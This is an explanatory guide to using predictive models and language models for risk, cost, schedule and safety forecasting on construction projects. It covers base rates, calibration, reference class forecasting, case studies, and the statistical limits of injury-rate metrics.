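# Predictive AI as decision support in construction and engineering: acceptable use and limits on reliance

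## Predictive models on construction projects and what they are used for

A predictive model is software that uses past data to estimate how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. On a construction project, the event might be a late steel delivery, a fall from a scaffold, or a retaining wall moving further than its designer allowed, and the quantity might be the final cost. Contractors, engineering firms and the operators of mines and energy plants use these estimates to decide where to send inspectors, how much money to hold in reserve and when to stop work. The statistical methods are largely the ones that banks and insurers use, but the data from projects is much poorer, and a wrong estimate can contribute to a death.

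### Why projects are hard to predict

A contractor has no long run of similar cases to predict from, whereas a bank that grants ten thousand similar mortgages a year can count the defaults and expect roughly the same number next year. Each construction project puts a new design on a new site, with a group of firms that may never have worked together. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026), written for the surveyors' professional body RICS, attributes part of the difference between the two industries to their records. A property owner keeps a portfolio's data in one place for years, while construction data "resets at each project boundary" and comes from many firms working to different standards. A model trained on a contractor's last forty projects has therefore learned from forty rather different jobs, and it is hard to know in advance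 which of them the next one will resemble.

Conditions also change within a project. A site may be mostly open excavations and heavy machinery in March, and by September most of the crew is working at height. The crew changes too. In AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), from the main US contractors' association, 83% of firms reported at least some turnover among new field workers in their first 90 days. Mines have a similar problem because every blast alters the rock face that the sensors monitor. Energy plants are a partial exception because a pump or turbine does the same work for years. This produces a long series of comparable readings, which makes its failures easier to predict than an accident to a person.

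Deaths are also hard to predict because they are rare at any one firm. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Construction Health and Safety Management* (Gbiengu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts US construction deaths in 2022 at 1,056, about a fifth of all workplace deaths in the country. But most firms have no deaths in most years, so their own records contain few or no examples of the event they most want to foresee. Modellers often predict more common events instead, such as minor injuries or near misses, and hope that these rise and fall with serious ones.

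### Three uses

The risk register is the oldest place for forecasts on a project. It lists identified risks, each with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a planned response. Teams have traditionally estimated the likelihoods by judgement. PYMNTS's *Construction Embraces AI Agents, Safety Systems and Robotics as Labor Pressures Mount* describes models trained on past project records that predict delays and identify risk hotspots. A planner might replace the team's guess of a 10% chance that the façade finishes a month late with a model's estimate of 30%, and then ask why the two differ.

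The second use is identifying incident trends. Large contractors collect thousands of free-text accident and near-miss reports that nobody has time to read together. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes software used in British industry to read old accident reports, identify hazard trends and map where incidents cluster. Some firms also rank their projects by expected injury risk.

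The third is monitoring, which uses live data. Chambers and colleagues give the example of cameras that warn when pedestrians and vehicles get too close. Monitoring of ground and structures more often uses movement sensors. Engineers set a trigger level, which is a measured or forecast value at which the team must take an action agreed in advance.

In these uses, the time available to question a model's output ranges from weeks, for a project manager reviewing a figure in the register, to perhaps two seconds, for a driver responding to a proximity alarm.

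### Predictive models and language models

Much of what construction firms now call AI is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It learns from very large amounts of text and produces text on request, such as a method statement, a contract summary or a draft risk assessment. A predictive model in the older, narrower sense learns from a table of past cases with known outcomes and produces a number.

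The two kinds of output need different checks. A draft risk assessment may omit a hazard or list a control that the site does not have, and a competent reader can catch such errors by walking round the site with the document. Readers can only tell whether to rely on a model's likelihoods by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened. If a model puts the chance of a flooded excavation at 15% and the excavation stays dry, that outcome is consistent with 15%, but also with 1% or 50%.

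Language models now both analyse project information and produce forecasts, so a product's name no longer shows which kind of checking it needs. They sort accident reports into trends. Construction firms are also testing agents, language models that carry out tasks across several programs, which PYMNTS describes as reading drawings, flagging schedule conflicts and identifying cost risks. Anyone can also ask a chatbot how likely an excavation is to flood, and it will give a figure in a fluent paragraph. The figure may be accurate, but the fluency is no evidence of that. Whenever the output is a likelihood or a forecast quantity, it makes sense to treat the system as a predictive model and ask how accurate its past predictions have been.

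### Decision support and its neighbours

Decision support is the use of a model to inform a decision that a named person makes and is accountable for. For example, a forecast of strong gusts at two o'clock, displayed in the site office, is only information if no particular decision depends on it. It becomes decision support when the lifting supervisor weighs it, along with the wind gauge and the shape of the load, in deciding whether a tower crane's two o'clock lift goes ahead. If the software displays "postpone to four o'clock", that is a recommendation, because the software supplies the decision and the supervisor accepts or refuses it. If the software locks the crane, that is automatic action.

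Chambers and colleagues found real cases well along this scale. Some systems recommend what maintenance a machine needs and how often. On some refuse trucks, a system stops the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone.

The line between recommendation and decision support is hard to maintain. A supervisor who has the time, evidence and authority to refuse a recommendation is still deciding, but one who accepts every recommendation has handed the decision over, whatever the procedure states. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the absence of an alert over other evidence, makes this more likely. It is therefore useful to monitor reliance, the degree to which a decision follows the model's output, whether or not the output is right.

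Construction professionals seem to trust AI less to make decisions than to prepare work or advise. The software vendor PlanRadar asked 2,330 of them how confident they were in AI on 18 everyday tasks, on a scale from −100 to +100. According to Khaleej Times' *AI in construction* (2026), average confidence was +43 where AI prepared the work or advised, and +20 where it made the decision. These are opinions collected by a company with a product to sell, and they don't measure how well the systems perform.

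One purchase can also cover several of these uses. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* analyses a platform of five agents bought together and arrives at five different regulatory positions, which is a good reason to classify each function separately rather than the platform by its brand name.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A person weighing a warning needs to know how often such warnings are right, which is usually less often than people expect. Suppose a contractor runs 20 sites for 50 weeks, or 1,000 site-weeks, and a serious incident happens in 10 of them. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the population the model is applied to, is 1%. If the contractor's model gives a warning before 8 of the 10 incidents and also flags 99 site-weeks without one, then 8 of its 107 warnings are right, or about 7%.

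| | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| No warning | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 warnings, 8 are correct, or about 7%, and the other 99 are false alarms, meaning that no event followed. Another 2 events occurred without a warning and count as misses.

A vendor could truthfully describe this same model as catching 80% of serious incidents, or as 90% accurate, since it classifies 899 of the 1,000 weeks correctly. But a program that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is close to meaningless for rare events.

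The low figure comes mostly from the base rate, the share of weeks that have an incident. If the same model, which catches 80% of incidents and wrongly flags 10% of quiet weeks, were used where 100 of 1,000 weeks have an incident, it would produce 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 47% of its warnings would be correct. Where only one week in 1,000 has an incident, fewer than 1% would be correct. A vendor's results from one group of sites therefore do not apply to another group with a different incident rate, even if the software works equally well on both.

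The warnings are still useful, because an incident is about seven times as likely in a flagged week as in an average one. If the contractor responds to each warning with an extra half-day inspection, it makes roughly 13 inspections for each incident the model predicts, which many firms would consider cheap. Closing the site for every flagged week would instead lose 99 weeks of work in which no incident would have occurred, about a tenth of the year's production. Two of the ten incidents still occur in unflagged weeks.

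Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model is well calibrated for the weeks it flags if it gives them a probability of 7%. If it gives them 60%, it picks out the same weeks but overstates the danger eightfold, and a manager who trusts the number will overreact at first and later ignore the warnings. Calibration alone is not enough either. A model that gave every week of the year a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated in this example but would not help anyone choose where to send an inspector.

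Ten incidents are also too few to check how well the model works. Catching 8 of them is statistically compatible with a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so after a full year on 20 sites the contractor could not tell an excellent model from a mediocre one.

### What British industry reports using

The broadest collection of real cases comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, which says it already requires a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work. Chambers and colleagues at HSE asked staff there to add examples they knew of to a database. From August to November 2024 they also ran an anonymous survey of seven open questions, mainly through LinkedIn. They removed 47 entries, including wish lists and complaints about AI, and kept 247 uses from 14 sectors, 150 of which came from the survey.

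About two-thirds of the cases fell into four areas, and the rest fitted none of them. Health and safety management, which covers risk assessments, incident analysis and training material, accounted for 25.9% of all cases. Control of plant and equipment accounted for 21.0%, occupational monitoring such as cameras and fatigue detection for 16.2%, and maintenance systems for 3.6%.

Generating health and safety documents accounted for 25.1% of all the British cases (about 62), while analysing incidents to predict future ones accounted for 3.2% (about 8). This suggests that firms have so far taken up writing tools much faster than forecasting tools. Research has a different emphasis. Construction accidents are one of the seven main themes that Gbiengu and colleagues identified across 181 studies of machine learning in construction safety.

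The percentages are approximate because a text-matching program assigned the categories. On a sample of 100, it was right 84% of the time for the four broad areas and 87% for the finer categories. The two breakdowns are also slightly inconsistent. Drone inspection falls under maintenance in the broad breakdown, but its 6.1% share of cases in the finer one is larger than the broad breakdown's share for all maintenance.

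Several of the many risks that respondents named concern workers, who may become less vigilant, lose skills they no longer practise, feel stressed by constant monitoring, or stop responding to alarms because there are too many. Others concern the output, such as a safety assessment that underestimates a hazard, a system that behaves unpredictably outside its training data, or a decision that nobody can explain after an accident. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, which summarises HSE's own report of the research, also lists failures to alert operators to real hazards and false alarms, the two errors in the table above.

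Chambers and colleagues state that the respondents selected themselves and do not statistically represent British industry. People who use AI and like it had more reason to answer, and one of the questions asked how AI had helped, which presupposes that it had. The call for evidence, HSE's *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), invited examples of AI on trial as well as in use, so the 247 examples mix experiments with routine practice. Mining and quarrying hardly appear. For computer vision, 23.5% of entries gave the underlying technology as "don't know". The study is good evidence that these uses exist and of what worries the people near them, but not of how common the uses are or whether they prevent injuries.

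### How many firms use AI

The best recent figure for AI use in British construction comes from the Office for National Statistics. In June 2026, 13% of construction businesses reported using at least one AI technology, compared with 58% in information and communication. Across all industries, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported doing so.

Other surveys give far higher numbers, mostly because their questions and respondents were different. Storey and colleagues collected 1,883 construction responses from around the world in early 2026; 39% reported early pilots, 19% regular use in specific processes and about 4% widespread or full use. A year earlier, 45% had reported no AI use, according to Construction Dive. That share has since fallen by more than a third. Respondents again ranked safety among the areas where they expected least from AI.

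In 2026 the law firm Jones Walker surveyed 125 construction executives in the United States and found that all of their companies were using, piloting or exploring AI. Contractor's *Construction AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Cybersecurity Controls* reports that 44% of the companies with revenue of $1 billion or more were deploying and scaling it, compared with 3% of those below $100 million. The largest firms named predictive scheduling as the most valuable application. Of all respondents, 18% had seen an AI error affect a bid, a schedule or a decision. *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, which found that 15% of North American respondents had fully integrated AI and that construction was behind other industries on policies for human oversight.

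Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, found that 43.5% of US construction workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 37.4% a year earlier. The figure was 51.4% in the first quarter of 2026, but such a large drop in three months is probably due more to sampling than to workers giving up the tools.

Hardly any of these figures separate predictive models from other AI. The ONS figures come closest, reporting that 12% of businesses with ten or more employees use machine learning to process data and 18% use language models, but they cover the whole economy. The share of construction firms that consult a predictive model before a safety decision is unknown. In the UK it is very likely a small minority, since only 13% of construction businesses report using any kind of AI.

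## Forecasts of cost, delay and hazards in the risk register

The simplest way to turn a risk register into a forecast is to multiply each risk's likelihood by its impact and add up the results. A 10% chance of losing £1m counts as £100,000, so ten such risks come to £1m. This total is the average loss over many imaginary repetitions of the project, but the firm will build it only once. If the ten risks are unrelated, the project has a 35% chance of losing nothing and a 26% chance of losing £2m or more.

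Project teams therefore simulate the range of outcomes. On each run, the software randomly selects which risks occur, using the likelihoods in the register, then draws a cost for each and adds them up. After several thousand runs, the analyst sorts the totals and finds the one at a chosen percentile. A contingency (the money a firm keeps in reserve) at the 80th percentile covers the losses in 80% of the runs. Managers have to choose the percentile because it depends on how often the firm is willing to run short.

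For delays, the equivalent method is quantitative schedule risk analysis (QSRA). The software draws a duration for each activity and recalculates the finish date. Adding up the individual delays would not work, because some activities can't start until others finish. For example, if three trades must finish before the ceilings can be closed, and each has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the ceiling work has only a 51% chance of starting on time.

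A predictive model can estimate the size of risks the team has already listed, or it can propose risks that nobody has listed. A wrong estimate is visible in the register, where a later review may correct it, but an omitted risk is harder to notice because the simulation gives it zero probability.

### When risks share a cause

The simulation must also account for whether the risks are related, as they often are on a construction site. Bad ground can slow the piling, flood the excavation, force a redesign of the foundations and keep a hired crane waiting, and a careful team may have entered each of these as a separate risk. The table compares three projects whose registers look identical. Each register lists ten risks, and each risk has a 10% chance of occurring and would cost £1m.

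| How the risks are related | Average loss | 80th percentile | 95th percentile | Chance of losing £4m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | £1m | £2m | £3m | 1.3% |
| 6% chance of bad ground, which triggers all ten; otherwise about a 4% chance of each | £1m | £1m | £10m | 6% |
| One cause triggers all ten or none | £1m | £0 | £10m | 10% |

A model that treats the risks as unrelated will give a 95th percentile of £3m for all three projects, which is less than a third of the correct figure for two of them. The 80th percentile is also misleading, because it falls as the risks become more closely linked. A firm that sets its contingency at that level would hold the least money for the project most likely to lose £10m.

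Most simulation software lets the analyst enter correlations between risks, but few people can say whether the correlation between flooding and crane hire is 0.3 or 0.6. It is usually easier to enter a shared cause, such as bad ground, as a separate risk and attach its consequences to it. Past data is of limited help because most contractors have very few projects where several things went wrong together, and a model needs such projects to estimate how often this happens.

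### Reference class forecasting

Forecasters can also ignore the individual risks at first and look at how similar projects turned out. The megaproject researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has done much to promote this method, called reference class forecasting. In *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, Budzier gives three steps: identify a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their results, and compare the new project with that distribution.

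Suppose a council estimates a road scheme at £100m and finds 20 comparable schemes, 16 of which finished no more than 32% above their estimates. If the council wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, it should set the budget at £132m. This figure already accounts for causes that affect several costs at once, because a past scheme that hit bad ground is counted with its whole overrun. Teams tend to need both of the corrections that Budzier says this method makes. It moves their best guess towards the typical result for comparable schemes and widens their range to match the spread of those results.

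The weak point is the choice of reference class. Budzier's example is Hong Kong's Express Rail Link, for which the comparison projects included French high-speed lines, and reasonable people could disagree about how relevant those are to a line in Hong Kong. Small classes are also unreliable at the extremes, since the 95th percentile of 20 schemes depends on the worst one or two. In 2012 the Hong Kong government commissioned a feasibility study that compared 25 of its own roadworks projects with 863 similar ones. A class that large largely avoids the problem of sample size, but people could still disagree about which projects belong in it.

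Researchers have also long disagreed about why projects overrun. The UK government made reference class forecasting mandatory in 2003, partly on the theory that planners are too optimistic. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (2018) reports that Love, a critic based in Australia, accused Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people" into blaming overruns on delusion or deception. Flyvbjerg replied that research shows the method works. The forecast can be accurate even if Love is right about the causes, as long as the same causes still operate. The dispute matters more when a firm asks for a smaller uplift because it has fixed the problem. Better estimating is a good reason for a smaller uplift if optimism caused the old overruns, but not if clients caused them by changing the design after approval.

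A reference class can't show where an overrun will come from, so the team still needs its register. In *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, Sing, Kazeem and colleagues studied how to combine reference class forecasting with register-based risk analysis, using 33 completed Hong Kong projects worth more than HK$36bn. One sensible way to combine them is to compare their totals. If the register adds up to 8% of the budget and similar projects overran by 30%, the team has probably missed something or treated linked risks as unrelated.

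### Models trained on past schedules

The start-up nPlan applies a similar idea to each line of a schedule. Its software learns from old projects by comparing the planned and actual duration of each activity. Network Rail (2020), which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, tested it on the Great Western Main Line and on signalling between Salisbury and Exeter, two projects worth over £3bn in total. Network Rail concluded that savings of up to £30m "could have been achieved" on the Great Western project, mainly because the software flagged risks that the team had not seen. It then planned to use the software on 40 projects, and on all its projects by mid-2021.

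The £30m estimate was made in hindsight and assumes that the team would have believed the warnings and that its response would have worked. The vendor case study *Network Rail improves project forecasting and reduces overruns with nPlan* adds that the Great Western completion date fell inside the forecast range, and that forecasts for individual activities were 75% accurate. A single date inside the range is weak evidence, because a wide enough range would contain almost any date. The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether "accurate" means within a day or within a month.

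A client could run a much better test at little cost by saving the forecasts before work starts and comparing them with the results afterwards. If 200 activities each have an 80th-percentile finish date, about 160 should finish by their dates. If only 120 do, the forecasts are too optimistic, and if 195 do, they are too cautious to be much use for planning. Activities within a project aren't independent, so the test needs several projects.

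Later results have the same gap. nPlan's *How AI-led forecasting and risk management is being used* covers the London tunnels of HS2, Britain's new high-speed railway, where the contractors flagged about 140 risks early. nPlan estimates the potential delay at 250 days, worth £120m, and says one site avoided £9.5m in extra costs. To judge the warnings, a reader would also need to know how many of the 140 were false alarms and how many delays came without a warning. Even an honest vendor would find false alarms difficult to count, because once a team has acted on a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The flagged risks that the team chose to leave alone are the most informative, and contractors could usefully record what became of them.

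The evidence on speed is better. According to nPlan, the Transpennine Route Upgrade, a large programme of railway works between Manchester and York, could previously run QSRA on each project once a month and on the whole programme every three to six months. It can now run an analysis whenever the schedule changes. nPlan's *Using AI to de-risk delivery and build trust with passengers* reports 80 analyses covering 400 milestones in six months, which would have taken one person three and a half years. The programme also credited the software with "removing the human bias" in the trade magazine Construction Management, which seems too strong. The model learns how far out planners' past estimates were, so its corrections depend on planners continuing to make the same errors. If planners discover that the software adds two weeks to every steel delivery, some will take two weeks out of the plan.

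### Hong Kong's early-warning system

Hong Kong's Development Bureau has a simpler model for its whole portfolio of public works. Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) describes how the consultancy developed it from records covering 2,700 combined years of construction and HK$450bn of spending. Unusually, Hong Kong's projects typically finish 15% under budget, and only 10% of them overrun. The bureau therefore wanted to find projects with too much money as well as those that needed more.

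The system compares each project's cash flow with the usual pattern for its type. It divides buildings into two groups at a height of 150 metres, and other works into two groups at a planned duration of six years. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the British Association for Project Management, gives the thresholds. A project gets a red flag if its spending is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile, a green flag if it is between the 30th and 70th, and an amber flag otherwise. Heads of department review the amber projects, and the Permanent Secretary for Development chairs meetings on the red ones. If current projects behave like past ones, 10% will get a red flag and 50% an amber one, so the amber reviews have to be quick.

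APM reports that the system correctly forecast a red-flag overspend 69% of the time, against 3% for flags assigned at random. This could mean that the system flagged 69% of the serious overspends, or that 69% of its flags were right. Those two figures can differ widely for the same model, as the table of warnings in the previous section showed. Comparing the system with random flags is also a weak test. Ian Heptinstall, a reader of the article, pointed out that the inputs look much like those of earned value analysis, a standard method that compares planned progress, actual progress and cost. He asked how the two compared. APM's article doesn't include that comparison, which would show whether the AI adds anything.

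A second model, a neural network, predicts final costs from the share of work completed, the planned duration and the share of the budget spent. Its error was ±8% on the cost of the portfolio, which is much easier to predict than the cost of one project because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If 25 equal-sized projects each had a typical error of 40%, and the errors were unrelated, the error on the total would be about 8%.

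The worked example in APM's article is a project that had spent 1% of its cash after one year of a planned three and a half, or 29% of its schedule. The system gave it a red flag. The project team expected spending to catch up, but the flag prompted senior managers to ask whether that was realistic, which is a good example of decision support. The cost forecast is less clear because the article gives the approved cost as HK$5.2bn in one place and the budget as HK$4.0bn in another. The model's prediction of HK$5.1bn could therefore be a small saving or a 28% overrun.

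Oxford Global Projects found the system as accurate as the best human cost estimates. This suggests that its main benefit is giving every project an estimate of that quality, since a government can't assign its best estimator to each of more than 500 projects. APM credits the tools with saving nearly €1.5bn a year through better budget allocation. Much of that may be money the projects would not have spent anyway, because they often came in under budget, but releasing it early for other work is still useful.

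### Language models and the risks nobody listed

All of these systems estimate outcomes for plans that people have already written. Language models are used to propose new risks, and researchers have mostly tested them by asking experts to judge the lists they produce. In *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT Use for Risk Management in Construction Projects* (2023), expert groups rated an early version of ChatGPT as moderately good. The risks it listed were mostly relevant, but it ranked them inconsistently.

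*Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?* (Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison, run in 2023. It used a fictional renovation of a 1930s health centre in Helsinki, part of which would stay open during the work. Sixteen Finnish construction professionals, with 4 to 39 years' experience, and OpenAI's GPT-4 each listed the risks, analysed the critical ones and proposed controls. Reviewers, who did not know that any answer came from AI, then scored two human answers and GPT-4's from 1 to 10. GPT-4 averaged 8.6 and the humans 5.7, and no human answer had a higher average than GPT-4's.

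The reviewers praised the breadth of GPT-4's answers but criticised them as generic. Several said that its list would suit any project or that some measures would be hard to carry out, and one complained that it had missed the usability of the workspace and the safety of people off site. The scores also depended on effort, because the professionals were volunteers answering a questionnaire and some wrote very little, while GPT-4 wrote at length. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could write a more thorough answer than a busy expert, but the building was imaginary, so nobody could check whose risks would have happened. When Nyqvist and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the answers, it gave its own risk identification 10 out of 10, compared with 8.2 from the human reviewers, so asking a model to check its own list is a poor safeguard.

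*Intelligent Risk Identification in Construction Projects* (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 606 pages of tender documents from a real project, a new court complex in Zagreb, and asked for the risks in each phase. Some of the results were specific and useful. For example, Gemini identified that the design of the deep underground garage relied on only nine boreholes, and that EU funding depended on a fixed deadline in 2026. However, the prompts named the relevant documents and stakeholders, and for the final phase they included an instruction to focus on late occupancy permits, so the models had some help in identifying relevant risks.

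No risk register for the project was available, so three experts from Croatia, Germany and the United States judged the lists. All three found them very or extremely useful as a starting point but trusted them only moderately. Each said the lists mainly lacked context or practical constraints. One said the models had overlooked conflicts between what the courts' users wanted and what the funder would allow, which the expert considered a major cause of early contract disputes. Another warned that the output was so detailed and convincing that it could be "incredibly misleading" without a human check. The researchers suggested that a local team might have added unexploded ordnance from past wars.

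Newer models will probably read the documents better, but they will still lack information that the documents leave out, such as a subcontractor's cash problems or a neighbour who is likely to object. Three experts' opinions are limited evidence. A more convincing test would be to give a model the tender documents of a finished project and compare the risks it lists with what went wrong. The researchers would have to choose a project that was not covered in the model's training data.

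Language models can also rate risks, but they may rate them lower than experts do. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human experts on 18 questions about cybersecurity risk. The models' average rating was 1.94, against 3.60 for the experts. The experts may have been too pessimistic, and results may differ in construction. Even so, before letting a language model fill in the likelihood column, a firm should check the model's ratings against those of its own staff, and against outcomes where it has them.

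### Anchors, long lists and deleted entries

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. The Zagreb researchers list anchoring among the human biases that AI could offset, but a model's output can also be an anchor. Claude illustrated the budget risk with a €70m estimate and a €90m market price. Those figures were only an example, but a manager who reads them first may estimate an overrun close to the 29% they imply. The simplest protection is for the team to write down its own estimates before opening the model's, and then discuss the largest differences.

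The same order works for lists of risks. A long and well-organised list looks complete, and a team that starts from one will mostly edit it. If the team and the model work separately, the overlap between their lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both have missed. Suppose the team lists 40 risks and the model 50, with 20 on both lists. The method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations suggests about 100 risks in total (40 × 50 ÷ 20), and the two lists contain 70 of them. The true number is probably higher, because people and models both find the obvious risks first.

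Teams then feel pressure to shorten long lists, and they tend to delete the wrong entries. Many registers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A tunnel collapse might score 1 × 5 = 5 and a late delivery of doors 4 × 2 = 8, so a team that cuts everything below 6 would delete the collapse and keep the late delivery. Simulation doesn't prevent this mistake, because an event with a 0.1% chance barely affects the 80th or 95th percentile. An analyst can delete the event, see no change in the contingency and conclude that the risk didn't matter.

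A contingency reserve can cover losses that money can repair, but it cannot compensate for a death. It therefore makes sense to keep any risk of irreversible harm in the register, whatever its score, with an owner and a control. It also makes sense to let software suggest additions to this group, but never deletions. A firm subject to RICS rules could note the bias towards low scores in its separate register of AI risks.

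### From a warning to a changed schedule

Even a good risk register has no effect until someone changes the plan. *The socio-technical gap* (Qureshi and Rai, University of East London, February 2026) points out that teams often review registers only monthly, and proposes connecting the register directly to the schedule. In this design, AI models collect warnings from sensors, cameras and documents. A "risk-to-constraint translation engine" converts each warning into a rule that scheduling software can apply, and the software then searches for a better sequence of work. For example, according to The Brighter Side's *AI could transform how construction projects are managed*, a hazard on camera could pause a task, and a predicted late delivery could move the work that depends on it.

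Qureshi and Rai illustrate this with a hypothetical case on the Transpennine upgrade. A camera detects groundwater entering the works, and the engine adds a constraint such as a compulsory curing period. The scheduler tries thousands of sequences in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the project updated with live data. The project manager then sees the effect of the delay and approves a recovery plan.

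Human approval therefore comes at the end, after the software has turned the warning into a constraint. A manager choosing between recovery plans that all include the same curing period has little reason to ask whether the camera was right or the period long enough. Qureshi and Rai say that camera alerts need human verification because poor light and obstructed views cause false alarms, but that check would be of little use unless it came before the software turned the alert into a constraint. For safety holds, they also want a digital sign-off before work resumes, which makes lifting a restriction harder than adding one. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* describes a similar weakness in chains of language-model agents, where errors occur at the hand-off between agents and no single owner sees them.

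The scheduler learns by trial and error to maximise a score. If the score rewards speed and low cost, they warn, the scheduler may overlap tasks until the site is crowded and dangerous. They conclude that the score itself must include safety, even when a manager gives final approval. They also note that under Britain's construction safety regulations, the human duty holder remains liable whatever the software recommends.

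Converting a probability into a constraint is harder than the groundwater example suggests. If there is a 30% chance that a delivery will be ten days late, the average delay is three days, but a three-day buffer is wasted if the delivery is on time and a week short if it isn't. A planner might instead keep the original date and line up other work for the crew. Each false alarm could also halt work that was safe to continue.

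Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a site. Qureshi and Rai describe the translation engine as a logic model whose algorithms are still to be written. They cite accuracy figures for its components from controlled studies, such as 87.3% for risk prediction, and expect performance in practice to vary with the site and the quality of its data.

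## What injury rates and incident trends can show

Construction firms have recorded injuries for decades, so most safety dashboards start from injury counts. The usual summary is the total recordable injury rate (TRIR), which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A firm with three recordable injuries in 350,000 hours has a rate of 3 × 200,000 ÷ 350,000, or 1.71.

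Clients use injury rates to choose contractors, and companies use them to judge managers and safety programmes. They often treat the difference between a rate of 1.2 and one of 1.6 as meaningful, although it may be the result of one or two injuries. The rate counts a cut finger that needs stitches the same as a death, and it leaves out near misses that could have killed someone.

### How much the rate varies by chance

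Injury counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen in a fixed period. If a firm expects λ injuries in a year, the probability of exactly N is λ^N e^(−λ) ÷ N!. A firm with 100 workers and a true rate of 1.0 recordable injury per 100 workers a year will have none in 37% of years, one in 37%, and two or more in 26%. Its recorded rate can therefore double or fall to zero by chance, even if the firm changes nothing about how it works.

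Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, therefore recommend reporting the rate as a range. They wrote the report for the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a group of companies and academics based at the University of Colorado. Their range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

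Here n is the number of hours worked, p̂ is the number of injuries divided by n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Because n is so large, the formula simplifies to x + 1.92 ± 1.96√(x + 0.96) for x injuries. A firm with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, with an interval of 2.92 ± 2.74, or 0.18 to 5.66. For other totals of hours, the formula's result is multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked.

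| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Injuries | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 1 million | 500 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 25,000 | 250 | 1.0 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

A firm would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 workers for a year, to narrow the range around an injury rate of 1.0 to between 0.95 and 1.05. If a firm with 50 workers has no injuries in a year, the range for its rate is 0 to 7.68, so a clean record at a small firm is weak evidence of a low rate.

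For a single injury, the Wilson interval is less accurate than Hallowell and colleagues say. They put it within 1% of more exact methods, but its lower limit is 0.18 and the exact limit is about 0.03, although the practical conclusion is the same. A bigger problem is that the Poisson distribution assumes every hour carries the same risk and that injuries are independent. Some phases of work are much more dangerous than others, and one scaffold collapse can injure four people. Both make counts vary more than the formula predicts, so the ranges in the table are probably too narrow.

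### Comparing two companies

Hallowell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary companies. Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.43 with a range of 0.69 to 2.95. Company C has 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.80 with a range of 0.54 to 1.19. C looks nearly twice as safe. They state that C's range lies entirely within B's and conclude that the two records are statistically indistinguishable.

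The conclusion is right, but the reason given for it is wrong. C's range starts at 0.54, below the bottom of B's, so the two ranges overlap only partly. Ranges can also overlap when there is a real difference between firms. If two firms work the same number of hours and have 40 and 62 injuries, their ranges overlap (29 to 54 and 48 to 79), but equally safe firms would differ by at least that much only about 4% of the time.

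A proper comparison starts by assuming that B and C have the same true injury rate. B worked 14% of the combined hours, so it should then have about 4.4 of the 31 injuries. The chance of it having seven or more is 13%, and the chance of a split at least as unlikely in either direction is about 19%. Researchers usually want a chance below 5% before they call a difference real.

The companies may still differ in safety, since B's true rate could be anywhere from 35% below C's to more than four times as high. Even if the true rates were exactly 1.43 and 0.80, the companies would need a little over four years of data at these hours to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, both would probably have different crews and work.

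### What ten companies' records showed

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten companies in sectors such as infrastructure, power, and oil and gas. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to past injury rates, chose the best, and tested its predictions against rates they had not used to fit it. The best models were right in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the report describes the injury rate as 96% to 98% random. Reasonable predictions needed more than 100 months of data. They also found no discernible association between the injury rate and deaths.

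Injuries can vary randomly from month to month and still depend on how a firm works. A firm that averages nine injuries a month has exactly nine in only 13% of months, so a forecaster who knew its true rate would still get most months wrong. This random variation makes monthly rates poor evidence about safety.

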